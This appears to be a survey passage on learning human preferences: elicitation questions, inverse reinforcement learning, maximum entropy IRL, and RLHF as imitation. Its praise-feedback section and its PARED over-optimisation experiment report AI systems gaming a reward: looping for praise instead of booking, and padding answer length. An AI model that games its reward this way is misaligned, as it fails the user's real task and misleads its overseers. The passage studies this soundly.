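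Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, apply the rule to products with many possible configurations. Wang and Boutilier compare ways of reducing minimax regret with as few standard gambles as possible. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, avoid the natural question of whether the person prefers the current recommendation or a strong rival, because their options are plans with several decisions and chance events, which people find hard to compare. Their algorithm instead asks the person to choose between the single outcome whose utility is most uncertain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. It sets the gamble's probability of the best outcome midway between the lowest and highest utility that earlier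 answers allow for the uncertain outcome. The algorithm stops when minimax regret falls below a threshold, which limits how much the person can lose.

That guarantee holds only if every answer is right. Suppose a traveller with a v of 30 clicks yes to the $50 question by mistake. The assistant rules out every v below 50 and calculates that B has no regret, but B is $60 worse for her than A. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, identify this as the main weakness of the minimax approach. A Bayesian assistant that expected one answer in ten to be wrong would still give v a 5 percent chance of being below 45, and later answers could raise that probability. But Bayesian methods need a prior, and Escamocher and colleagues consider them too slow for many live conversations.

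Their alternative is to draw a large set of candidate weights and count how many of the person's answers each candidate contradicts. The system keeps the candidates whose counts are within a margin of the lowest, and stops when all of them rank the same option first. A single wrong answer has little effect. If one answer in ten is wrong, then over 20 questions where a false candidate and the true weights predict different answers, the false candidate contradicts 16 more answers than the true weights do on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7.

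The calculation uses the same error rate for every question, but people make most of their mistakes when the options are almost equally good, as the choice models of the last section assume. Such mistakes do little harm in the flight example. A traveller whose v is 47 may well answer the $45 question wrongly, but the resulting flight is only $8 worse for her.

### Learning the most from each answer

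A system can also choose the question it will learn most about the person from, regardless of the decision it has to make. Bıyık describes two versions of this approach from robotics, where people compare pairs of trajectories and the system estimates the weights in a reward function. Sadigh and colleagues introduced one version, volume removal, in 2017. Each answer makes some weights less plausible, and the system picks the pair that maximizes this reduction in the worst case, when the person gives the less informative answer.

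Under a noisy choice model, this rule gives a nearly perfect score to a pair of nearly identical trajectories, because each answer has a probability of about one half. But the person can't tell the two apart, so the answer is just noise.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given weights w)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time has 0.29 bits. The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure even if the system knew the weights, so subtracting it penalises questions that are hard to answer.

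Suppose the traveller's v is equally likely to be 20 or 60, and her β is 0.02. If the assistant asks her to choose between two identical flights, her answer has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it comes from her own uncertainty, so the gain is zero. Asking her to choose between A and B gains 0.34 bits. If the assistant instead offers two flights, one ten hours faster and $400 more expensive than the other, she takes the faster one 98 percent of the time if v is 60 and 2 percent of the time if v is 20. This question gains 0.87 bits and is also easier for her to answer.

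Statisticians use a related measure, Fisher information, for how precisely an answer pins down an unknown near its current estimate. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* derives it for the Bradley–Terry model. For v it is

(β × hours saved)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of choosing the faster flight. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two flights are equally attractive, and the other factor favours flights that differ a lot. If v is about 60, saving ten hours for $600 gives nearly nine times as much information per answer as comparing A with B. With several unknown weights, the same formula produces a matrix, and a common rule is to pick the question that most increases its determinant. This steers the system away from repeating questions about trade-offs it already understands. In one driving simulator, the course reports, choosing comparisons in a similar way taught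 a car to keep its lane after 30 questions and to avoid collisions after 70.

At a v of 60, though, the $600 question is a toss-up for the traveller. Early on, when the candidates for v are far apart, the system can find questions that she can answer easily but whose answers it can't predict. Once the candidates are close together, any question that separates them will be a close call for her too.

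The table compares four yes-or-no questions of the form "Would you pay this much to save an hour?" It assumes that v is uniformly distributed from 20 to 100 and that the person answers without error.

| Price in the question | Expected value | Worst-case regret afterwards | Information about v |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $15.63 | $0 | 0.90 bits |
| $50 | $15.00 | $20 | 0.95 bits |
| $60 | $10.00 | $60 | 1.00 bits |
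| $80 | $0 | $100 | 0.81 bits |

An assistant that maximises information asks about $60, because that splits the range in half. One that is meant only to get this booking right asks about $45. Both questions are reasonable, but the first is more useful if the traveller flies every month, because a better estimate of v will also help with future flights. Knowing only that v is above 45 helps with little beyond the choice between A and B.

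### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that could be reused in this way. They studied how donor hearts are allocated in the United States, where experts have written rules that sort candidates into 68 priority tiers by urgency, blood match and distance. The rules are under review. The feasible policies change with medicine and the supply of organs, so weights that fit only today's options would soon be out of date.

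They asked people about the results of the system as a whole, using six measures:

- average years of life gained per donor heart
- the share of patients still waiting who survive for a year
- the share of patients who receive a heart within a year
- the transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate among patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels, where less is better

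Each question showed two invented sets of results side by side. In one example, option A had 95 more transplants a year and served disadvantaged patients better, while option B gained 0.7 more years per donor and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

The algorithm assumes a linear utility with six weights that sum to one, and it works in two phases. The first is a cutting-plane method, which tracks the region of weights that fit the answers so far. It finds a central point of that region and asks a question whose answer will cut the region near that point. The algorithm switches to the second phase after at most 30 questions, because cutting can stall when high precision is needed.

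The second phase starts from millions of hypothetical results, treated as vectors and scaled to the same length. With a linear utility, a person's favourite is the one whose six values are in the same proportions as the person's weights, so finding the favourite also finds the weights. The algorithm draws a small random sample and has the person rank it through pairwise comparisons. It then uses the ranking and earlier answers to discard every candidate that can't beat the best of the sample, and repeats until few enough remain to compare directly. If the person answers without error, the final weights are guaranteed to be within a chosen distance of the true ones, and the expected number of questions is bounded.

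In simulations with six measures, asking random questions failed to reach the target within 250 attempts. The combined algorithm needed fewer questions than either phase alone. Attribute-wise binary search, an existing method, needed about as few questions as the combined algorithm, but when answers were noisy, the combined algorithm's error was 30 percent smaller.

### What 26 people's answers can show

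Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to members of academic communities. The 26 people who finished it answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. Another 22 people gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. Answering forty questions is therefore feasible for some people, but nearly half of those who started the survey did not finish it.

Each participant then answered ten more random questions as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8 percent of the answers. Excluding "too close to call" answers, which almost always count as errors because the model would have to predict an exact tie, the figure is 80.0 percent. With those answers still excluded, it rises to 93.6 percent if a prediction also counts as correct when the model assigns the rejected option a utility at most 0.1 higher than the chosen one. Most of the model's mistakes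 were therefore on pairs to which it assigned similar utilities. The 80 percent figure is the fairer measure of how often the model predicts a choice, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

A linear utility can't express a threshold, such as refusing any policy that lets waiting-list survival fall below some level. To look for such patterns, the researchers gave language models the answers and explanations of the 13 participants who had written any explanations, and had the models predict the test answers. The linear utility predicted 82.3 percent of the test answers correctly. The language models got 64.6 to 73.1 percent right without the fitted weights, and at most 79.2 percent with them. The gap between 82.3 and 79.2 percent is only four of the 130 test answers, and two of the three language models were small (GPT-5.4 mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters). The comparison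 gives no reason to abandon linear utilities here, but it is weak evidence that the participants' preferences were linear.

Averaged over participants, years of life gained had a weight of 0.37 and waiting-list survival 0.28. The other four factors had weights between 0.04 and 0.12. Weights varied widely between participants. The weight for hard-to-match patients had a standard deviation of 0.16, larger than its average of 0.10.

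The researchers then looked for a policy that would score well under the average weights. They computed the best possible allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of who would arrive and when, then trained a neural network to imitate it without that knowledge. They tested the network in a simulator that replayed the patients and donors of April to December 2019.

| | Current rules | Most life years first | Optimised policy | Best with hindsight |
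|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra years of life from each heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival for a year while waiting | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
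| Utility with the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy reaches 95 percent of the hindsight optimum, compared with 66 percent for the current rules. Most of that improvement doesn't require the survey, because a policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain, ignoring the other five measures, reaches 92 percent. The elicited weights add the other three percentage points, mainly through more transplants for the two disadvantaged groups.

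The life years in the table are also estimates, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. A policy that selects patients by predicted benefit will tend to pick those whose benefit is overestimated, so the real gain over the current rules is probably smaller than the simulated one. The utility scores measure success by the participants' own average weights, so we can't use them to check whether those weights are right. More than half of the participants had doctorates, and more than half lived in the Northeast. Patients, donor families and surgeons may weigh the six measures differently. The study did turn people's answers into a working policy, which most elicitation experiments don't attempt.

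### Asking about patients or about results

In earlier work on organ allocation, researchers mostly asked people about individual cases. In kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), studied which of two patients people thought should come first. For lungs, American officials set the weights in a scoring rule partly through an exercise in which people judged which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, was more important if all else was equal. That question is hard to interpret because the answer depends on how large the differences are. Whether price matters more than time, for example, depends on whether $5 or $500 is at stake.

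Zilberstein and colleagues object that asking questions like these confuses means with ends. Someone may put the sicker of two patients first to prevent deaths on the waiting list. Whether this works depends on how many hearts become available, who else is waiting and how long very sick patients live after surgery. Respondents can't work this out in their heads, but a simulator can estimate it. On this view, people should say what results they want and leave the ranking of patients to the optimiser.

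The argument works if people care about rankings only because of their results. Some may think that the patient who has waited longest has a claim to the next heart, even if honouring such claims saves fewer years of life. None of the six measures captures that, so a participant who believed it had no way to express it. Asking her to choose between two patients would give her a chance to do so. People may also find two patients easier to picture than two columns of national statistics. One could test how much this matters by eliciting weights over results and then showing the same participants pairs of patients as the optimised policy would rank them. If participants rejected many of the rankings, either the six measures leave out something they care about, or the participants misjudge the results of the rankings they prefer.

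## Can preferences be inferred from watching people act?

Every question in the last section used up some of the traveller's patience. The assistant can learn from her past bookings without any extra effort from her, and it may have years of them. It can learn to copy how she books, or it can try to infer what she wanted and pursue that.

### Copying what people do

Behavioural cloning takes the first course. The data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that the person took there. Training looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable:

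maximise the sum over recorded pairs of log π(a | s)

Training a system to imitate people is ordinary prediction and needs no theory of preferences. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that was trained to mimic human drivers.

A cloned policy's mistakes can compound because its actions determine which situations it meets next. People who drive in the middle of the lane leave few examples of how to steer back from the edge. If a policy cloned from their driving drifts a little to the right, it gets a view of the road that is rare in its data, so it steers less reliably and drifts further.

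Suppose a policy errs on 1 percent of steps while it stays in familiar situations, and never recovers after its first error. In a 10-step task, it is off course for about half a step on average. In a 100-step task, it is off course for 37 steps on average, which is 70 times as many for a task ten times as long. If it could recover from each error immediately, it would average only 1 step off course in the 100-step task. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, cite the general result that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the task's length.

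Their tutorial also reports newer, more favourable results for cloning. If a policy minimises the cloning loss exactly, its guarantee does not weaken on longer tasks. The example above holds the error rate per step fixed, but a policy that gives whole trajectories nearly the right probability must make fewer errors per step on long ones. Training a neural network doesn't reliably reach the exact minimum, though, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how much the shortfall matters. Compounding errors are therefore a risk to check for in each application.

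### The reward that explains everything

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the second course. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start from the case where the observer knows the person's whole policy and the policy is optimal. A policy π is optimal for a reward function if no departure from it pays. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the condition, which must hold for every action a:

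(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

R lists the reward of each state, and V lists the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state onwards. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. In words, the policy's action must lead to at least as much expected discounted reward as any other action.

These conditions are linear, so a computer can quickly search for an R that meets them. But R = 0 in every state always meets them, because whatever a person does is optimal if nothing matters to her.

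Ng and Russell address this by choosing the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards. This excludes the all-zero reward function, but the choice can be arbitrary. If the traveller books A, optimality implies only that v, the dollar value she places on an hour, is at most 45. A's advantage over B is 180 − 4v dollars, which is largest at v = 0 if v can't be negative. The rule would therefore set the value of her time at zero after one booking of a cheap flight, although the booking fits v = 30 just as well.

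Assuming optimality also rules out inconsistent choices. If she books A in March and B in June at the same prices, both bookings are optimal only if v is exactly 45.

### Matching averages without finding the reward

Four years later, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform well without settling which reward is right. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a driver, the features might record whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. Adding up the features along a trajectory, with later ones discounted, and averaging over trajectories gives the policy's feature expectations:

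μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The policy's expected total reward is then w · μ(π). So if a learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, the learner earns what the expert earns under any weights at all, including the unknown true ones. The algorithm gets there as follows:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, within a fixed size limit, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
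3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the listed policies by picking one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the procedure stops after a limited number of rounds and that the mixture falls short of the expert by no more than the tolerance. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows only slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. One of their test environments was a grid of 16,384 squares divided into 16-by-16 blocks, each with its own reward, so the learner had only 64 averages to match.

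The weights it finds along the way may differ from the expert's, so an assistant that only matches her behaviour can miss a better option. In the flight example, suppose the traveller booked A five times and B five times, paying $390 and travelling 7 hours on average. An assistant that flips a coin between A and B matches both averages and serves her as well as she served herself, whatever v is. If flight C then becomes available at $390 and 6 hours, it is better than the coin flip for anyone who values time at all, but the goal of matching her averages gives the assistant no reason to switch.

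### Weighing rewards against each other

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for one reward function with a probability distribution over all of them. They name preference elicitation as one motive, since there the reward itself is what the observer wants to know. The method applies the Bayesian updating from the choice models above to sequences of actions. It assumes that a person in state s takes action a with probability

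P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / (sum of exp(βQ*(s, a′)) over all actions a′)

where Q*(s, a) is the total reward from taking a and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a single booking, Q* is simply the flight's utility, and the formula is Luce's.

Take two hypotheses about the traveller, v = 30 and v = 60, equally likely at first, with β at 0.02 per dollar. If v is 30, flight A is better by $60 and she books it with probability σ(1.2), or 0.77. If v is 60, B is better by $60 and she books A with probability 0.23. The assistant sees her book A:

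P(v = 30 | A) = (0.5 × 0.77) / (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.23) = 0.77

A second booking of A raises this to 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or 0.92. If she then books B, it drops back to 0.77. An inconsistent record no longer forces v to be 45.

Allowing for mistakes also deals with the zero reward, which fits every record under the optimality conditions. A traveller who cared about neither money nor time would book each flight half the time, so she would book A twice in a row with probability 0.25. That probability is 0.59 if v = 30 and 0.05 if v = 60. When a record shows a pattern, indifference therefore fits it less well than a reward that predicts the pattern.

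How much the assistant learns depends on what the traveller had to choose between. Suppose the fast flight on her usual route costs $400 more and saves the same four hours. She would take the cheap one more than 95 percent of the time under either hypothesis, so seeing her take it raises the probability that v = 30 only from 0.50 to 0.51. An assistant that asks questions can offer her a more revealing pair of options, while one that watches has to learn from whatever choices come up.

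For longer tasks, computing Q* is the slow part. Ramachandran and Amir's method, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through possible reward functions and has to work out the best behaviour for each one it tries. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, which walks through values of Q* instead, because computing a reward from Q* takes far less computation than computing Q* from a reward. Looking only for the single most probable reward function takes less computation still. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that most earlier IRL algorithms amount to doing this under some choice of prior and likelihood. The margin rule that set v to zero can thus be seen as an implicit strong prior belief.

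### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected to assigning probabilities one action at a time. For example, drivers might have three equally good routes across a city. At the first junction, they choose between route 3 and a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. The action-by-action formula splits drivers evenly at each junction, so 50 percent take route 3 and 25 percent take each of the others. On the return trip, the percentages change because drivers reach the junctions in a different order. In some networks, the formula doesn't even make the best route the most probable one.

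Their model assigns probabilities to whole routes:

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f is the vector of route features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, θ is the vector of their weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible routes. Equally good routes now have equal probability. The method is called maximum entropy because, of the many distributions over routes that match the average features of the drivers' trips, it uses the one with the highest entropy. That distribution favours no route more than the averages require.

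The algorithm fits θ by comparing the average features of the drivers' trips with those of the model's routes and moving each weight in proportion to the difference. If the drivers average two left turns per trip and the model's routes average three, the weight on left turns goes down. When the differences reach zero, the model matches the drivers' feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. A real city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up exp(reward) over all the ways to finish from each point. It then works forwards to find how often the model's routes use each road.

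The formula is Luce's rule with routes as the options, so it has the same red bus problem. If routes 1 and 2 share most of their length, they are almost the same route, and an indifferent driver may well split evenly between that route and route 3. The action-by-action model, which predicts 50, 25 and 25 percent, would then be more realistic. The noise can also be interpreted in two ways, as it could for McFadden. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always take their best route but the observer sees only some of what they care about, and it derives maximum entropy IRL as a special case.

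Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy, then fitted the models to a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end points.

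| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL did best, giving the drivers' real routes nearly three times the probability, on a geometric average, that the action-by-action model did. But most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning weights for the roads. In the last column, the action-by-action model already achieved 7.7 of the 9.9 percentage points that maximum entropy IRL gained over the fastest route. These scores measure how well the models predicted the drivers' routes, not how well they identified what the drivers wanted.

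The 2008 formula is only an approximation when chance affects the results of actions, because it assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each decision depend only on what the person could know at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of IRL at that point.

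### Demonstrations for language models

Writing an answer is also a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to produce the next state. Sun and van der Schaar point out that everything in this Markov decision process is known except the reward.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good written answers and train the model to give a high probability to each next token in those answers. This is behavioural cloning, with the same formula as before. OpenAI used it as the first stage in training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A similar drift occurs here, because the model continues an expert's text during training but its own text in use, so a wrong date in its first sentence becomes a premise for the rest. Text is more forgiving than driving in one respect, because the effect of adding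 a token is predictable.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, infer a reward from the same written answers. They start from a fine-tuned model and repeat three steps:

1. Let the model write its own answers to the prompts.
2. Fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating the demonstration as the winner over the model's own answer every time.
3. Train the language model to score higher on that reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

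This procedure uses no human comparisons. Under the exact objective behind it, the reward model changes in proportion to the difference between its average gradient on the demonstrations and its average gradient on the model's answers. Ziebart and colleagues used the same rule for left turns, with a list of weights instead of a neural network. The main assumption is that the demonstration is always better than the model's answer, which becomes harder to defend as the model improves.

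In one test, a model with 1 billion parameters learned from 10,000 summaries written by a model with 6.9 billion. A GPT-4 judge preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24 percent of the time after fine-tuning alone, and 33 percent after the IRL procedure. In a second test, two rounds of the procedure using UltraChat, a set of dialogues, raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation test, from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, a related method that has no separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

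On a benchmark for picking the better of two answers, the reward model's average accuracy rose from 56 to 70 percent, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62 to 49 percent, no better than guessing. A reward learned from demonstrations covers only what they show, and conversations chosen for their quality may rarely include refusals. The summaries also can't show that demonstrations make human comparisons unnecessary, because developers had already trained the large model on such comparisons.

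### A reward with eight features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, build a reward that a person can inspect. Their method, PARED, reduces every answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the answer's length, and the proportions of various topics in it. A logistic classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers using these numbers, their squares and their products. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that it is a demonstration. As the model changes, they retrain the classifier on the model's recent answers.

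Despite the title, the demonstrations came from AI models. For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the trained model's answers against the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
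|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then the two quality scores as reward | 73.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Here, each pair consists of a demonstration and one of the model's own answers.

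PARED does better than plain cloning when there are few demonstrations. With plenty of them, plain cloning does better, and PARED is useful as a second stage. In the most informative comparison, the third row, simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made the fine-tuned model worse, so the classifier had learned something from the demonstrations about how much of each quality to aim for. That finding did not carry over to a Gemma model, where PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1 to 61.8 percent, but maximising the scores raised it to 75.9 percent. The reward also does not come from the demonstrations alone, because two of the eight features depend on how a language model scores helpfulness and harmlessness.

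Because the reward was readable, Wiliński and colleagues could diagnose a training failure. In one run, they fitted the classifier once and then froze it. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the classifier came to rate the model's answers as more typical of the expert than the expert's own. The weights on length and on its square were both positive, so the model could generally raise its reward by writing more. This was over-optimisation, and the win rate was only 58.1 percent. Retraining the classifier along the way kept answers near 648 tokens. When the researchers removed length from the features, the frozen version scored 83.7 percent and the retrained one 84.6 percent, so most of the benefit of retraining came from correcting the problem that the length feature had caused.

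### Is RLHF a kind of imitation?

The methods above apply the techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to demonstrations. Conversely, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that RLHF is itself a form of imitation learning, in which the model learns to imitate the answers that people chose.

They begin with a policy that takes the reference model's probability for an answer y and scales it up or down according to a reward r:

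π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)) / Z

This is the maximum entropy formula with the reference model's habits built in. Now clone the chosen answers, by picking the r that makes them most probable. For a chosen answer y₁, the quantity to minimise is

−r(y₁) + log(sum over all answers y of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)))

Nobody can compute a sum over all possible answers. Xiao and colleagues replace it with the two answers in the comparison, as if the reference model wrote the chosen answer y₁ half the time and the rejected answer y₂ the other half. Apart from a constant, the expression becomes

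−log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

which is exactly the loss for fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model. In the second stage of RLHF, the language model maximises this reward minus a KL penalty of weight λ. With λ = 1, that is the same as bringing the language model as close as possible to the policy π above, so on this argument both stages together copy the chosen answers.

Zeng and colleagues reach a similar view in their tutorial. IRL treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible answers, while RLHF treats a comparison as a choice between two, so the two reward-learning problems are the same when only two answers exist.

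The flight example shows why the half-and-half step matters. Suppose a reference model recommends A and B equally often, and the traveller, with v = 60, picks B in 77 percent of comparisons between them. With λ = 1, RLHF produces an assistant that also recommends B 77 percent of the time, so it copies her choices exactly, including her lapses. If we add flight C and she compares every pair equally often, she chooses A, B and C in 12, 37 and 50 percent of comparisons. RLHF with unlimited data and λ = 1 recommends them 10, 32 and 58 percent of the time. The assistant now imitates her only approximately, because she chooses between two flights at a time, while it chooses among three.

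Lowering λ widens the difference. In the two-flight case, the assistant recommends B 92 percent of the time with λ = 0.5 and almost never recommends A with λ = 0.1. Developers often use values that low. A low λ helps if her bookings of A were slips, because the assistant avoids mistakes that a clone would repeat. But it also makes the assistant's behaviour depend more on the fitted reward and less on the mix of answers that people chose, so errors in the reward matter more.

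Xiao and colleagues also argue that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers usually works less well than RLHF, even though, on their account, both have the same target, because the two would agree only with complete data and unlimited computation. In practice, fine-tuning spreads probability over everything in the data, including rare and mediocre answers, while the second stage of RLHF concentrates it on answers with high reward. Fine-tuning on chosen answers also leaves out the rejected ones, so a model trained only on the traveller's chosen flights would never learn which flights she had turned down.

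## What can a system learn from corrections, feedback and working alongside a person?

So far the flight assistant has asked its traveller questions and studied bookings she made for herself. Once it starts booking flights, she will also react to what it does, perhaps by thanking it, complaining, or changing or cancelling a reservation. Each reaction is evidence about what she wants, but the assistant needs a way to interpret it.

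### Praise and blame

A system that treats praise as reward can learn to repeat whatever earns praise instead of finishing its task. Suppose the traveller says "good" whenever the assistant asks a sensible question. An assistant trained to collect as much praise as possible would keep asking sensible questions and never buy a ticket. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier researchers often ran into such loops.

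Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoid the loop with a method called TAMER. They argue that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered where it will lead, so the learner does not need to add up future praise. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program fits a model that predicts the feedback for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In fast tasks, the program spreads the credit for a key press over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second, because people take time to react.

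Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by giving them feedback, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to get there and had still learned nothing after the first 500.

TAMER treats feedback as a label on an action, so the same action should get the same feedback however the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback also depended on what the agent had done before. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people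 gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected total reward from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V is the expected total from following the current policy throughout. For a traveller with v = 60, flight B is worth $60 more than A and $30 less than C. The assistant's first booking of B therefore has an advantage of +60 if it has always booked A, or −30 if it has always booked C.

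Their algorithm, COACH, does not model the feedback at all. It adjusts the policy directly after each signal f:

change in parameters = learning rate × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Praise therefore always makes the latest action more likely, but under TAMER it may not. In one test, a trainer taught a robot to stay still near a ball by rewarding it many times in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. That single reward was lower than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER reduced its estimate for staying still, and the robot drove forward.

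The dog experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence for the advantage function. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet people marked it down as much as the dog that had got worse. Knox and Stone had also suspected that trainers raise their standards over time, and had chosen a learning method that could adapt to changing feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when feedback does follow the advantage function, and proved that a modified version converges whether people report reward, advantage or the policy they want.

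Newer methods ask for less precise feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) have people rate whole trajectories with labels such as bad, neutral or good, then fit a reward that ranks the trajectories in the same order. The numbers assigned to the labels don't matter. During learning, the method can merge the lower categories and add new ones at the top to allow for rising standards. Its theoretical guarantees assume that people never put a trajectory in the wrong category.

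### Corrections and written rewards

Robots that work near people have usually treated a push as a disturbance, yielding while the person pushes and then returning to their original motion. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. If someone moves a robot's arm away from a laptop, the robot should keep its distance from laptops for the rest of the task. Pushes are imprecise, so the method also tries to limit what the robot learns from accidental parts of the movement. Losey and colleagues report better task performance and more satisfied users. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the idea to several pushes that make sense only when taken together.

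A reward function that somebody has written down can be evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

Suppose a programmer tests the flight assistant on a route where every flight takes five hours, and writes "reward = −price". Every value of v leads to the same bookings on that route, so under inverse reward design the written reward leaves the assistant as uncertain about v as before. Taking the reward literally would instead set v to zero on every route.

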